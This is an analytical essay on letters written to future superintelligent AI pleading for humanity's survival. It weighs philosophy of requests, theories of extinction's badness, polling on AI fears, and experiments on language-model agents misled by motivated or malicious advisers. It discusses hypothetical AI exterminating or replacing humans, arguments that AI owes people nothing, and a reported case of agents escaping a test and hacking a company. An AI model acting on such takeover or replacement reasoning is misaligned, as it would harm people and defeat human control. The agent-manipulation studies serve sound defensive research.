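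Not every desire seems to give other people a reason to satisfy it. Mossé's *How Requests Create Reasons* gives the example of someone who asks you to fly abroad to fetch a toothbrush they left behind on holiday. The wish to live gives a much stronger reason, because nearly everything else a person wants depends on staying alive. But it is probably not the only reason against killing, or even the main one. Killing a newborn baby would be terrible even though the baby has no opinion about its future. So even if an AI concluded that desires have no moral weight, it could not infer that it may kill people.

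### Whether asking adds a reason

Philosophers disagree about what a request adds even between friends. In *Giving Practical Reasons*, Enoch (2011) imagines that he is writing a mediocre paper on a topic that doesn't interest you. You have no reason to read his draft until he asks you to. Enoch thinks you already had a conditional reason to read it if he asked, and that by asking he meets the condition.

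A grocer who raises the price of milk also makes a condition true, and so gives you a reason to shop elsewhere, but that isn't a request. Enoch therefore adds that someone making a request intends to give you a reason, intends you to recognise this, and intends the reason to depend on your recognising it. A letter writer can easily have all these intentions. But asking an AI to spare people gives it a reason to do so only if it already has a conditional reason to spare them if asked, and an AI that doubts it has this conditional reason won't learn that it does from being asked.

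*The discretionary normativity of requests* (Lewis, 2018) considers a request to someone who already knows what the asker wants. Sioned is running for election and wants her friend Ffion to manage the campaign, which would require considerable sacrifices in Ffion's work and family life. Ffion knows this, and Sioned knows that she knows, but neither mentions it. Lewis thinks that when Sioned finally asks, Ffion gains a reason to help, although she has learned nothing new. Adding a condition to Enoch's account, he says that the request gives Ffion a reason only if she values Sioned in a way that nobody could oblige her to, such as with affection, admiration or pity.

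This is a problem for people who write to an indifferent AI. But Lewis also describes entreaties, in which the speaker asks for this kind of regard as well as for help. For example, Carrie knocks on a stranger's door and asks to hide inside, but can't say why. The stranger, Anita, would normally refuse even to consider it. Carrie is asking Anita both to let her in and to care about her enough for the request to count. Most letters to future AI are entreaties, so they can succeed only with a reader that can start to care.

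According to Mossé's summary of Geoffrey Cupit's *How Requests (and Promises) Create Obligations* (1994), someone who asks you for something is trusting you, so you have a reason not to disappoint them. Mossé worries that this is circular, because the person's disappointment may be justified only if they were already entitled to create a reason by asking. The view also fits the letters poorly, since a writer who bluffs the AI, or warns it about hidden code that will punish it, doesn't obviously trust it.

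In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Stephen Darwall imagines someone standing on your foot. Telling them that it hurts gives them a reason to move if they have any sympathy. Darwall thinks telling them to get off gives them a different reason, which depends on your authority to make the claim and on their being accountable to you. This authority doesn't require power, so a human could have it over a superintelligence. But if an AI can't be accountable to anybody, the letter writers can only give it the first kind of reason, by telling it that it is hurting them.

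### A reader who already knows

Weltman (2022), in *What Makes Requests Normative?*, argues that a request gives you a reason only by revealing information, such as that somebody wants the salt. He imagines a party host who announces that his requests and his wishes will express equally strong desires. The host then requests the carrot on a guest's left and wishes aloud for the one on the right, but the guest has time to pass only one. Weltman thinks the guest should pass whichever is easier. If he is right, the request gives the guest no more reason to act than the wish does.

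He would also say that Ffion learns something. If two people share a cat and one asks the other to clean the litter box, both may already know whose turn it is, but the request still shows that the delay has become annoying enough to mention. Ffion learns from the request that Sioned wants help badly enough to ask despite her pride.

*The Paper Chase Case and Epistemic Accounts of Request Normativity* (Weltman 2024) discusses a harder case for Weltman's view. An academic knows that a colleague is coming to ask for comments on a draft, and slips out through the back exit. If the request would add nothing, it is hard to see why anyone would run from it. Weltman answers that the academic wants to be able to pretend not to have known. Once a third colleague has seen everything and could expose the pretence, running no longer has any point.

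He supports this with a case about two neighbours who regularly look after each other's cats. One learns that the other is going to a conference, and arranges a trivial trip for the same dates to avoid being asked for help. Nobody has made a request, but the neighbour who arranged the trip has behaved about as badly as if he had refused one. An AI that skipped every plea in its training data so that it could say nobody had asked would be in much the same position.

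Weltman's account seems about right on survival. Very few of the world's roughly eight billion people have written to a future AI. If asking to be spared added much, an AI would have noticeably more reason to spare Turchin than to spare his neighbors, which is hard to believe.

Even someone who thinks that requests create reasons can accept this conclusion. Mossé thinks they do, but points out that a swimmer who asks a lifeguard to save a drowning friend is politely demanding what the lifeguard already has a duty to do. If killing people is wrong, "please don't kill us" is the same kind of demand. Mossé also imagines that you can save either Drew or Dorie from drowning, and that only Drew asks for help. Any reason his request creates is probably too weak to matter when lives are at stake.

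Asking could matter more for the smaller requests in the letters. In Mossé's main example, you have a duty to help strangers sometimes but not every time, so you can walk past someone studying a map in the subway and tell yourself you will help the next one. If the person with the map asks you for directions, you need a better excuse. Byrne's request to be remembered is more like this case. An AI presumably has no duty to remember everyone who ever lived, but if it ought to do some people such favours, it could reasonably start with those who asked.

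### Undiscovered morality and unfeeling minds

Some of the letters' moral arguments would apply even if no one had asked the AI for anything. Miller and his co-authors suggest in the 2023 Appeal that there may be a universal morality that science or mathematics could reveal. They think it might include valuing biological life and the prevention of unnecessary suffering, so an AI that hasn't found it yet would be wise to keep humans alive.

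The rival Appeal treats this as funny. It argues that people define good as whatever benefits humans, so machines might as well define it as whatever benefits machines. But a rule that favours whoever states it isn't universal, whether the speaker is human or machine. The objection shows at most that people are bad at finding a universal morality, and a superintelligence might do better.

The rival author also asks what would happen to an AI that defied such a morality. Perhaps nothing would happen. An AI could learn that killing people is wrong and kill them anyway, just as people do things they know to be wrong. Some philosophers think that you can't sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling some inclination to avoid it. If they are right, an indifferent AI may never make the judgment. The Appeal's argument therefore works only on an AI that would want to obey a universal morality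 if it found one. It gives such an AI a good reason to be careful, because extinction is hard to reverse, but it doesn't guarantee that the morality will favour keeping humans.

The Appeal claims that an unfeeling AI's preferences deserve less weight. The rival author raises a different objection, saying that humans called themselves persons by a standard only they could meet. This may be true of intelligence or language, but many animals can feel. The rival author's own anger about live turtles in keychains makes sense only because turtles can suffer.

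Someone might instead hold that having goals is enough to matter morally, even without feelings. But a chess program has a goal of sorts, and hardly anyone thinks we wrong it by switching it off when it is winning. A defender of this view would need to explain what a superintelligence has that the chess program lacks. Reflection and long-term plans are plausible answers, so the Appeal's principle is reasonable but far from certain.

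The principle could also work against humans if the AI does have feelings. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets far more pleasure from everything than people do, so a rule of maximising total pleasure would require people to sacrifice everything to it. A superintelligence with much richer experiences than ours might come close to being one. The usual reply is that some acts are wrong even when the one who gains feels more than the one who loses. The moral case for sparing people then needs a rule against killing as well as a principle about whose feelings count.

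### Debts to creators and cruelty to animals

Miller and his co-authors remind the AI that humans made it and produced the data it learned from. They use this reminder mainly to bargain, but it also suggests that the AI owes its creators something.

Most people think that children owe their parents more for years of care than for conceiving them. Companies build AI for their own purposes, and nobody can ask an AI beforehand whether it wants to exist. The rival Appeal compares working for humans to being a slave to chimpanzees and growing bananas forever. Most people have contributed to AI only by writing something that a company later collected, so any debt to them would be small.

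The main plea, that AI not kill people, doesn't depend on AI owing them for its existence. It would be wrong for a child to kill its parents even if it owed them nothing, just as it would be wrong to kill the neighbours. A debt would matter more for larger requests, such as Turchin's for a millionth of the AI's resources. One commenter on the Appeal suggested a better way for people to come to deserve something from AIs, by promising them rights and preservation and not threatening them. Another suggested a commitment never to turn any AI off completely, only to slow it down or archive it. If people kept such promises, an AI would have more to thank them for than its existence.

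The rival author's argument about animals is harder to answer. Most people think their intelligence and creativity entitle them to use chickens and pigs as they wish. The author thinks anyone who has taken part in this has no right to expect better treatment from a cleverer AI.

This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that greater intelligence confers such a right. They can abandon the principle, but then they need another justification for what farmers do to chickens. The argument still doesn't show that an AI would be right to kill people. If the farmer's greater intelligence doesn't justify shredding live chicks, an AI's wouldn't justify doing the same to the farmer. If it does justify shredding them, the author has no reason to be angry about it.

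The argument may weaken people's right to complain more. Mossé suggests that hypocrisy can undermine your standing to ask for something. For example, if you have neglected a duty to help a friend, you are badly placed to ask that friend for the same help. But in this example, the friend is the one you let down. If a farmer begged a hen for mercy, she could point to how he had treated her, but it is less clear that an AI can give this answer on her behalf. The AI would have a better case if people had mistreated it. Many humans, including all small children, have also had no say in how farms treat animals.

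A person who begs for mercy may not be claiming a right to it, so the rival author's own hope for mercy is consistent.

### What would be bad about extinction

The letter writers mostly take for granted that human extinction would be terrible, but philosophers disagree about why. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates Going Extinct, the process by which everyone dies, from Being Extinct, the state of the world afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. The main views differ over whether Being Extinct matters as well:

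- On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that brings it about. Torres holds a view of this kind, with some qualifications.
- On further-loss views, Being Extinct is an additional loss, because there will be no more happy people, art, science or moral choices.
- On pro-extinctionist views, Being Extinct is better than continuing to exist, even if the process of getting there would be horrible.

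The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for a further loss. He compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys the whole future. Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity survived another 10 million years, with a steady population and lifetimes of 100 years, there would be 500 trillion more people.

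In one of Torres's examples, an AI ends humanity without killing anybody. It persuades everyone that having children is wrong, and the species dies out over 120 years. Torres thinks an equivalence theorist should have no objection if the AI used honest arguments and nobody felt forced. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick would have objected, since he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". The table compares this case with a massacre and with the small captive colony that the rival Appeal recommends.

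| What the AI does | Equivalence views | Further-loss views | Most pro-extinctionist views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone violently | Terrible, because of the suffering and deaths | Terrible, and the lost future may be far worse than the deaths | The killing is terrible, but the empty world is an improvement |
| Honestly persuades everyone to have no children | Not bad | A huge loss | A good way to reach a better state |
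| Kills all but a few thousand captives | Almost as bad as killing everyone | Much less bad, if their descendants could one day rebuild | The killing is terrible, and people go on being born |

The AI's victims in the first row have a strong complaint on all three views, so the letter writers can object to being killed without first settling how much the distant future matters. The Gaia Liberation Front, which wants to wipe out humanity with engineered viruses for the sake of the environment, is a rare exception.

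Miller and his co-authors are too quick to dismiss people who favour extinction. They tell the AI that such people probably have psychological problems and may not understand what they want. But David Benatar, one of the best-known pro-extinctionists, has an argument that doesn't depend on his state of mind. He says that if nobody exists, the absence of pain is good, while the absence of pleasure isn't bad, because nobody is missing it. He concludes that it is better never to be born. He may well be wrong, but an AI would have to find the mistake in his argument. Benatar also opposes killing people to bring about extinction, so quoting him to the AI would help the authors' case more than insulting him does.

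The disagreement matters more for the letters' fallback requests. As a last resort, Turchin asks for a painless, instant death. That would remove the suffering, so an equivalence theorist who agrees with Epicurus that death can't harm the person who dies might have no objection left. Most people would still object, because the victims would lose the rest of their lives.

On Sagan's assumptions, a 300-year delay like the one Chakrabarti asks for would allow about 15 billion more people to live, only 0.003 per cent of the possible total. A further-loss theorist who counts future lives should therefore consider the delay almost worthless unless the AI changes its mind in the meantime. For an equivalence theorist, a delay would save everyone now alive, but the AI would eventually kill other people in their place, unless humanity had died out voluntarily first.

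### Friendly readers and indifferent ones

Several commenters on the 2023 Appeal doubted that any AI could be a suitable reader for it, since an AI that cares about people will spare them anyway and one that doesn't care won't listen. One, replying in the voice of a squiggle maximizer, pointed out that a friendly AI wouldn't need the arguments. Another relayed a comparison between making such an appeal and arguing with a steel rolling machine as it grabs your arm.

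But an AI could also care about people only a little. Suppose that it would gain 1 unit from doing something that people might object to, and that if they do object, they would lose 200 units. Let w be the weight it gives to their losses compared with its own gains, and p the probability that they object. It will refrain if

w × p × 200 > 1

If w is 0, the AI goes ahead whatever people want. If w is 1, it refrains whenever p is above 0.5 per cent. If w is 0.01, it refrains only if p is above 50 per cent, so a letter that raised p from 40 to 60 per cent would change its decision.

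Telling an AI what people want does little to support the letters' most important request, which is not to kill people. Any AI that has read a reasonable amount of human writing is already nearly certain that people object to extermination. If it still wants to kill them, it must be giving their losses too little weight, and more evidence about what they want won't change that.

The letters can be much more useful to a friendly AI, which still has to find out what people want in detail. A commenter complained that a superintelligence would already know all the arguments in the Appeal. It may well be able to work out every argument for uploading human minds, but it can't tell from the arguments alone that Turchin would be delighted and Roa horrified. It could ask them while they were alive, but after their deaths their letters would be some of the best evidence available.

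Even a request to "spare humanity" needs explaining. Torres notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include a superintelligence built on Earth. An AI that used this definition could kill every human and still conclude that it had spared humanity. The letter writers who say they want people to live, in good conditions and without a ruler, make this misunderstanding less likely.

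People can also use a letter to give permission. Weltman describes a friend who wants to eat healthily and plans to ask you to intervene if they order anything unhealthy. If you cancel their french fries before they have asked, you have overstepped, even though you were right about what they wanted. He says this is because the request would have given you their consent, and a correct guess can't replace that. So even an AI that predicted Turchin's wishes perfectly should not copy his mind without his permission. He gives it in his letter, at least for himself. Weltman adds that when a desire is very unusual, you should check that the person hasn't changed their mind. An AI should therefore ask Turchin again if it can.

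The dilemma is still a problem for the main purpose of most letters. Evidence of a wish can move only a reader who already gives wishes some weight. A plea is meant to make the reader start caring. Carrie made one at Anita's door, but Anita was a person who could feel pity. At best, training on a letter might make a model care slightly more about people without persuading it of anything. One commenter on the Appeal thought it would make more sense to plead with the people trying to build such an AI.

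## How far the letters speak for other people

Fewer than twenty people wrote the best-known letters to future AI, and nobody chose them to represent anyone else. Chakrabarti admits in a footnote that people who write such a letter "obviously do not represent all humanity". But most of the writers say "we" and ask for things on behalf of eight billion people.

### Who writes to a future AI

To publish one of these letters, a person has to expect AI to become extremely powerful, think a text might affect what it does, and care enough to spend hours writing the letter. It also helps to read LessWrong or a similar forum, where most of the writers got the idea. Someone more afraid of another disaster has little reason to address a letter to an AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll of Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, AI ranked fifth by the share who were at least somewhat concerned.

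This kind of selection can make a rare wish look common. As a made-up example, suppose that one person in ten wants an AI to recreate them after death, and that these people are 50 times as likely as anyone else to write to an AI. About 85 per cent of the letters would then come from people who want to be recreated. Collecting ten thousand letters instead of a hundred would give a more precise estimate with the same bias.

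Selection matters most for the unusual wishes. It matters much less for the wish to survive, since there is plenty of other evidence that most people have it.

### Ten letters from one template

The writers also borrow from one another. Twelve of the 31 footnotes in the 2023 Appeal cite Turchin, and Chakrabarti copied parts of the Appeal. The Appeal also invited readers to influence the training data of future models by sharing copies. How often a plea appears online may therefore show how hard somebody tried to spread it rather than how many people agree with it.

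Suppose, for simplicity, that either 60 per cent or 20 per cent of people care whether an AI could undo what it does to humanity, and we don't know which. Suppose also that people who write their own letters ask for reversibility if and only if they care about it. A letter that asks for it is three times as likely if the figure is 60 per cent, so it is 3 to 1 evidence for the higher figure. If ten people write separately and all ask for it, the evidence is ten 3s multiplied together, or about 59,000 to 1.

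Now suppose one person wrote a letter and nine others pasted it without reading it. The nine copies would contain the request whether or not anyone else cared about it, so only the original counts, and the evidence is back to 3 to 1.

It is different if ten people read the template and each decide whether to sign it. Signing is easier than writing, so some people will sign without caring about this particular request. Say that 80 per cent of those who care would sign, and 40 per cent of those who don't. The chance that a random reader signs is then

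0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64

if 60 per cent of people care, and 0.48 if only 20 per cent do. Each signature is weak evidence, at 1.33 to 1, but ten out of ten readers signing gives about 18 to 1. That is far less than ten separate letters would give, but a good deal more than nine thoughtless copies.

People who refuse to sign also count as evidence. If another ten people read the template and declined, the evidence would instead favor, by about 2 to 1, the view that few people care. Nobody knows how many readers of the 2023 Appeal would have declined. Some commenters thanked the authors, one called several of the arguments laughable, and another compared the letter to a scared dog whimpering before its master. The complaints are hard to interpret, because someone who finds the passage on aliens silly may want to survive as much as anyone.

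Chakrabarti hoped to eventually move the *Epistle* to a blockchain-based system where other people could amend it and language models could contribute. A record of which person backed which line would be much more informative than a list of signatures, as long as it distinguished people from models.

### Asking people who would never have written

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* is the largest attempt to ask ordinary users what they hope for. For one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview with a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The interviewer asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and later whether AI could develop in ways that went against what they valued. Claude then sorted the answers, recording one main wish for each person but every concern they raised.

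The most common wish, at 18.8 per cent, was to do better and more meaningful work. Others wanted to grow as people, get their lives organised or have more free time. The leading concerns were unreliable answers (26.7 per cent), jobs and the economy (22.3 per cent), and the loss of human autonomy (21.9 per cent). Existential risk, which included uncontrollable AI as well as extinction, came last of the thirteen main concerns, at 6.7 per cent. That is still about 5,400 people in the sample, hundreds of times as many as have written well-known letters. One of them, an American software engineer, said that if people build superintelligence without solving alignment, "then nobody gets to grow up".

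These people had all found AI useful enough to keep an account, which probably makes them more hopeful than average. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 54 per cent of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users. Anthropic's interviewer also asked about hopes before concerns, and some people may have been reluctant to tell Claude how much they feared machines like it.

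A second study avoids part of this problem because it includes people who never use AI. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over through YouGov's online panel in November and December 2025, and weighted the answers to match the population. Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases such as cancer was among the choices of 48 per cent, and helping people with disabilities among those of 36 per cent. When given a list of 20 possible harms, 64 per cent were worried about job losses, 56 per cent about people becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52 per cent about misinformation.

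AI "going rogue" worried fewer people than criminal use, surveillance or terrorism did. According to Anthropic's summary, only three of the harms worried a majority, and every one worried at least a quarter. The summary gives no exact figure for rogue AI, but the share must have been between 25 and 50 per cent.

Anthropic sells AI, so it has a motive to publish hopeful results, but it also reported that only 15 per cent of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about the technology. Independent pollsters have found much more fear. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, found that 38 per cent of American adults were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35 per cent were somewhat concerned.

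| Study | Who answered | How the danger came up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, interviews | 80,508 Claude users, December 2025 | People had to raise it themselves | 6.7% mentioned existential risk |
| Anthropic, survey | 51,993 Americans, November and December 2025 | One of 20 harms on a list | 25–50% worried about rogue AI |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | A question about human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

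Much of the gap between 6.7 and 73 per cent probably comes from how the questions were asked. Many people who would not have thought of a danger themselves will agree that it concerns them once a pollster names it. The news also changed in between. By September 2026, OpenAI had said that its AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company, and a researcher had left Anthropic with a public warning about extinction.

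The word "concerned" is ambiguous too. Someone might be very concerned about extinction because they think it is likely, or because it would be terrible even though they think the chance is one in a hundred. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters that asked about likelihood instead, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

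Small changes in a poll's wording don't always affect the results. In 2023 YouGov repeated an earlier poll without the assumption that AI could end humanity, and without first mentioning a proposed pause in AI development. The level of concern barely changed, with 46 per cent of adult citizens very or somewhat concerned.

### A tick in a box and forty pages

Telling a pollster that you are concerned takes a few seconds. Only 6 per cent of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and about 2 per cent thought it likely and did. The letter writers presumably have more in common with this 2 per cent than with the 73 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll.

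Jain's headline, that these voters "don't care", goes too far. People may leave extinction off a list of political issues because they don't think any candidate can prevent it, or because they need to pay the rent this month. But the result does show that a large poll can measure how many people share a fear and still reveal very little about how much it matters to them. Turchin's forty pages have the opposite weakness, since they show how much a fear matters to one person but very little about how many others share it.

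Polls also go out of date. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of American liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023 and 61 per cent are now, while the figure for conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Letters go out of date too, but less noticeably, because they stay online in their original words and a model may read them decades later.

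### Wishes that match and wishes that don't

None of these studies asked people whether they want humanity to survive, presumably because the answer seemed obvious. That wish is also missing from the main categories in Anthropic's interviews, but people could hold it and still not mention it when asked what they would like AI to do for them. The high levels of concern in the polls are better evidence of what people want, and they support the letters' main request.

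Many people also share Turchin's hope that illness and ageing will become curable. Besides the 48 per cent who put curing diseases among their top hopes, 57 per cent of adults in Annenberg's spring survey expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research. But people can want a cure for cancer without wanting to abolish death, and even Roa could have chosen the same answer.

The most surprising match is with oimo-satooka's fear of being ruled by a kind AI. In the interviews, more than three times as many people raised the loss of autonomy as raised existential risk. Most of them probably had something smaller in mind than a world government run by machines. A student in Japan, for example, felt that Claude was the one drawing the line between the two of them, and that even the opinion the student had just given was not quite their own. Still, the letter describes an extreme version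 of a common worry, while the more famous letters concentrate on existential risk, which fewer people mention without prompting.

Public opinion only partly matches Chakrabarti's concern for ecosystems. In the Annenberg summer survey, 48 per cent of respondents expected AI to be bad for environmental protection, and 61 per cent opposed new data centres in their area. Opposition to a data centre may come from worry about electricity bills or noise, so it is weak evidence that people share Chakrabarti's hope for the whole biosphere.

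Other wishes appear only in the letters. None of the published survey results mentions a wish for an AI to freeze people's brains before killing them, revive the species later, delay extermination for a few centuries or remember one particular person. Some respondents might have liked these ideas, but they could only choose from the options listed. The letters are the better method here because they let people ask for things that pollsters would not have thought of.

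Several letter writers promise to treat AI kindly, which seems unusual. Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 possible concerns, and the suffering of AI systems worried them much less than any of the other 15. The writers' promises may show real sympathy for machines, or they may only be part of the bargain. Either way, an AI would be wrong to take them as a sign of how most people feel.

The letters leave out nearly everything that people told Anthropic they wanted in their daily lives. A software engineer in Mexico was happy to leave work on time, pick up the children from school and play with them. Others wanted savings, a business of their own or somebody to talk to at three in the morning. An AI could spare every human being, as the letters ask, and still take everyone's job. Job loss was the most common worry in every US state. The writers may care about jobs too, since people pleading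 for their lives don't usually mention work.

Polls also show a wish to slow AI development, which hardly appears in the letters. In Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults, 55 per cent said slowing it down would be good and 13 per cent said it would be bad. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow it but not to stop it. This wish is rare in the letters because it is a request to companies and governments, which can act on it now, while the letter writers are mostly addressing a machine that doesn't exist yet.

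When Quinnipiac asked people to choose which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose AI agents doing harm on their own. CBS News found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, so many of the 52 per cent probably fear both. But nearly all the letters are about AI acting on its own, since pleading with a future AI can't stop a human from misusing an earlier one.

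### Speaking for people who disagree

The letters are good evidence of what their writers want, because the writers know their own wishes and would lose out if an AI misunderstood them. Neither reason applies when the writers describe other people's wishes. A writer who wants to live benefits if the AI believes that everyone else does too, so that claim is not evidence about other people unless the writer supports it.

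Miller and his co-authors claim that people who favour extinction are "likely suffering from psychological problems", and mention only evolutionary psychology in support. Natural selection may well explain why few people want their species to end, but it doesn't follow that those who do are ill. Natural selection also favours having children, and that doesn't mean people who use contraception are ill.

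They suggest that these people, and any AI that wants to kill everybody, may not understand what they really want, but they don't raise this doubt about themselves. Chakrabarti also applies the doubt to the letter itself.

Chakrabarti also rewrote the passage about psychological problems. The *Epistle* calls support for extinction "a controversial view" with complex ecological, philosophical and psychological roots, and says that it isn't strongly represented among people who have thought about the matter. This is much fairer, but the claim about how few people hold the view has no figures to support it. A footnote on people who "seem to advocate for extinction" could also mislead readers, because it refers them to both David Benatar, who does advocate for it, and Torres, who doesn't think that extinction would be an improvement.

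The polls don't show how many people would welcome being replaced by AI, because the pollsters didn't ask. In the Quinnipiac survey, 11 per cent were not concerned at all that AI might threaten human survival, but most of them may think that it won't. The 13 per cent who told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing AI would be bad may be hoping for new medicines. Probably very few members of the public would welcome replacement. But both letters raise the issue because an AI's makers might be among those who don't mind human extinction, and a poll of the public would reveal little about the views of a small group of engineers.

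The 2023 Appeal asked only for a discussion with "us". Chakrabarti improves on this by proposing that the AI itself consult "some reasonably representative subset of humanity" before it replaces people. But near the end, Chakrabarti describes the people to consult as "reflective humans". This is a different group, since people who enjoy reflecting on the fate of the species are the ones who already write letters to AI.

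### What defenders of replacement say

People who would accept the end of humanity don't all want the same thing. Benatar's argument against being born also counts against creating artificial minds that can suffer. Defenders of replacement want minds to continue and think it needn't matter much whether they are human.

The best-known image of this position comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected intelligent machines to outgrow humanity as children outgrow their parents, and to seek their own fortunes while humans faded away. He thought little of value need be lost, because the machines would carry human culture forward. On this view, mourning the change is like wishing one's children had never left home.

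Chakrabarti borrows the phrase "mind children" to argue for the opposite conclusion. Much of an AI's training data consists of human stories, poems and theories, so the AI may have enough in common with humans to want to keep them. A defender of replacement, who also sees AI as inheriting human culture, could reply that if the AI already has everything worth keeping, it doesn't need humans.

The *Epistle* also passes on some other challenges to the idea that humans should stay in charge:

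- Nick Land, a philosopher, questions the value of the human, and even whether "the human" is a coherent category.
- Thomas Metzinger describes an "ugly biological bootstrap-phase", and Chakrabarti wonders whether people cling to it for longer than it is useful.
- Chakrabarti finds it incoherent for people to spend centuries trying to create something greater than themselves and then try to keep it subservient.

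Land and Metzinger are not allies. The anti-natalist AI in Metzinger's scenario would rule out many successors as well as human babies, and describing that scenario doesn't mean he hopes for it. Chakrabarti is sympathetic to these thinkers but still wants humanity to survive, so the letter is weaker evidence of what they want than their own books.

The disagreement between Moravec and the letter writers depends partly on what humanity's machine successors would be like. Chakrabarti doesn't want a universe of "mere 'paperclips'", and Moravec's comparison with children would make little sense if the machines inherited nothing that people value. If the machines felt nothing, nobody would be left to enjoy what they had inherited. But even if they were happy and wise and shared human tastes, most of the letter writers would still object to dying to make room for them.

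## Whether language models keep wishes and claims apart

A careful reader of Turchin's letter can be nearly certain that he wants to live and still doubt that an AI would gain anything by letting him live. A language model that keeps wishes and claims apart would do the same. Learning that the writer has a stake in the answer would lower its confidence in his arguments, but not in his wish. Most of the relevant experiments give an already trained model text to read in context, and nearly all of them test how models respond to the arguments rather than the wishes.

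### Advice, spied answers and adverts

Wu and colleagues, who compared models with the formula for motivated speakers, ran three experiments. In the simplest, two players looked at pictures of blue and yellow circles and worked out the difference between the number of each color. Player 1's pictures were easier than Player 2's but had the same answers. After guessing, Player 2 saw a number from Player 1 and could revise the guess. The number was either advice that Player 1 had chosen to send or Player 1's real answer, which Player 2 had "spied". Advice deserves more suspicion because the players competed for a reward in some versions of the game.

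GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles, in 30 trials of 20 pictures for each version of the rewards. Both models changed their guesses less after advice than after a spied answer, as people do. They also changed them more when the players shared a reward than when they competed. But when asked to reason step by step, the models became much easier to influence. In three cases out of four they moved more than 60 per cent of the way towards Player 1's number, while people move about a third of the way.

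The second experiment reused the advisers and bonuses from the study in which people judged a credit card tip, and its recommendations covered finance, property and medicine. The models rated how good the recommended option was. In separate conversations, they rated how much they trusted each adviser and how attractive each bonus was, so the researchers could calculate the formula's predictions from each model's own ratings.

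The four large models that answer without a long chain of reasoning (the two from the first experiment, plus Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B) gave answers that correlated with people's at 0.92 to 0.94. The correlations were lower for the reasoning models, at 0.86 for o1, 0.71 for o3-mini and 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 followed the formula fairly well when it was receiving the advice itself (0.79), but not at all when it was helping a user who had received it (−0.14). Small models generally did badly, and the answers of the worst, Gemma 3-4B, correlated with people's at only 0.27.

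In the last experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked three models how good the product was, how much the channel gained from the deal, and how much viewers could trust the channel. The correlations between the models' product ratings and those the formula predicts from their other two ratings ranged from −0.01 to 0.19, depending on the model and the prompt.

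Adding a sentence that asked the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in all twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the rise was statistically significant in eight. The highest correlation was still only 0.31. Short adverts fitted the formula better than long ones, which suggests that the other details in long adverts made the models less likely to account for the motive. A model may therefore also fail to account for Turchin's motive when it reads forty pages of his writing.

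The low correlation shows that the models used their own opinions of the speaker inconsistently, which could make them too trusting of some letters and too suspicious of others. It doesn't show that they believed the adverts. A model that distrusted every advert equally would also score close to zero, because its ratings wouldn't vary with the channel's incentives.

### Newer models and bad advice

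Developers have long since replaced the models in those experiments. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on jobs an AI agent might really do. The agents had to find a safe download among infected websites, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, or choose the one code change that fixed a security hole. Another model, GPT-5, had the right answer and sent the agents suggestions, which the researchers had instructed it to make either helpful or misleading.

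Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71 per cent of the time. Good advice raised this to 91 per cent, and bad advice cut it to about 31 per cent. The study used only 24 tasks, but every model did worse with a malicious adviser.

The agents could often tell that the advice was bad. When the researchers asked them to rate the suggested action from −1 (harmful to the goal) to 1 (ideal), they gave bad suggestions −0.47 on average and good ones 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents failed because they trusted the adviser naively, rather than because they couldn't judge the advice. This is probably mostly right, though an average of −0.47 is consistent with the agents misjudging a fair number of the bad suggestions.

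A warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 percentage points. A more elaborate remedy recovered 36, by splitting the decision into separate queries:

- One query reads the advice and works out which action the adviser wants.
- Another rates that action without seeing the adviser's words.
- Another chooses an action as if there were no adviser.

A short calculation then compares the agent's record with a running estimate of how useful the adviser is. This method comes closest in the recent research to keeping a wish apart from a claim, because the agent finds out what the adviser wants before judging whether it is a good idea.

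The method is also very cautious. If the agent's score for its own ability is 0.71 and the adviser's score starts at 0.5, then by Robinson and colleagues' formula the agent will follow a single suggestion against its own choice only if the suggestion is rated above about 0.92. The method therefore lost 17 of the 20 points that good advice had added. It would have a further disadvantage with letters, because the query that rates an action doesn't include the reasons for it. Leaving out the reasons is sensible for testimony, such as Turchin's claim to know a secret, but his calculation about space stations is an argument that the AI could check and learn from if it read it.

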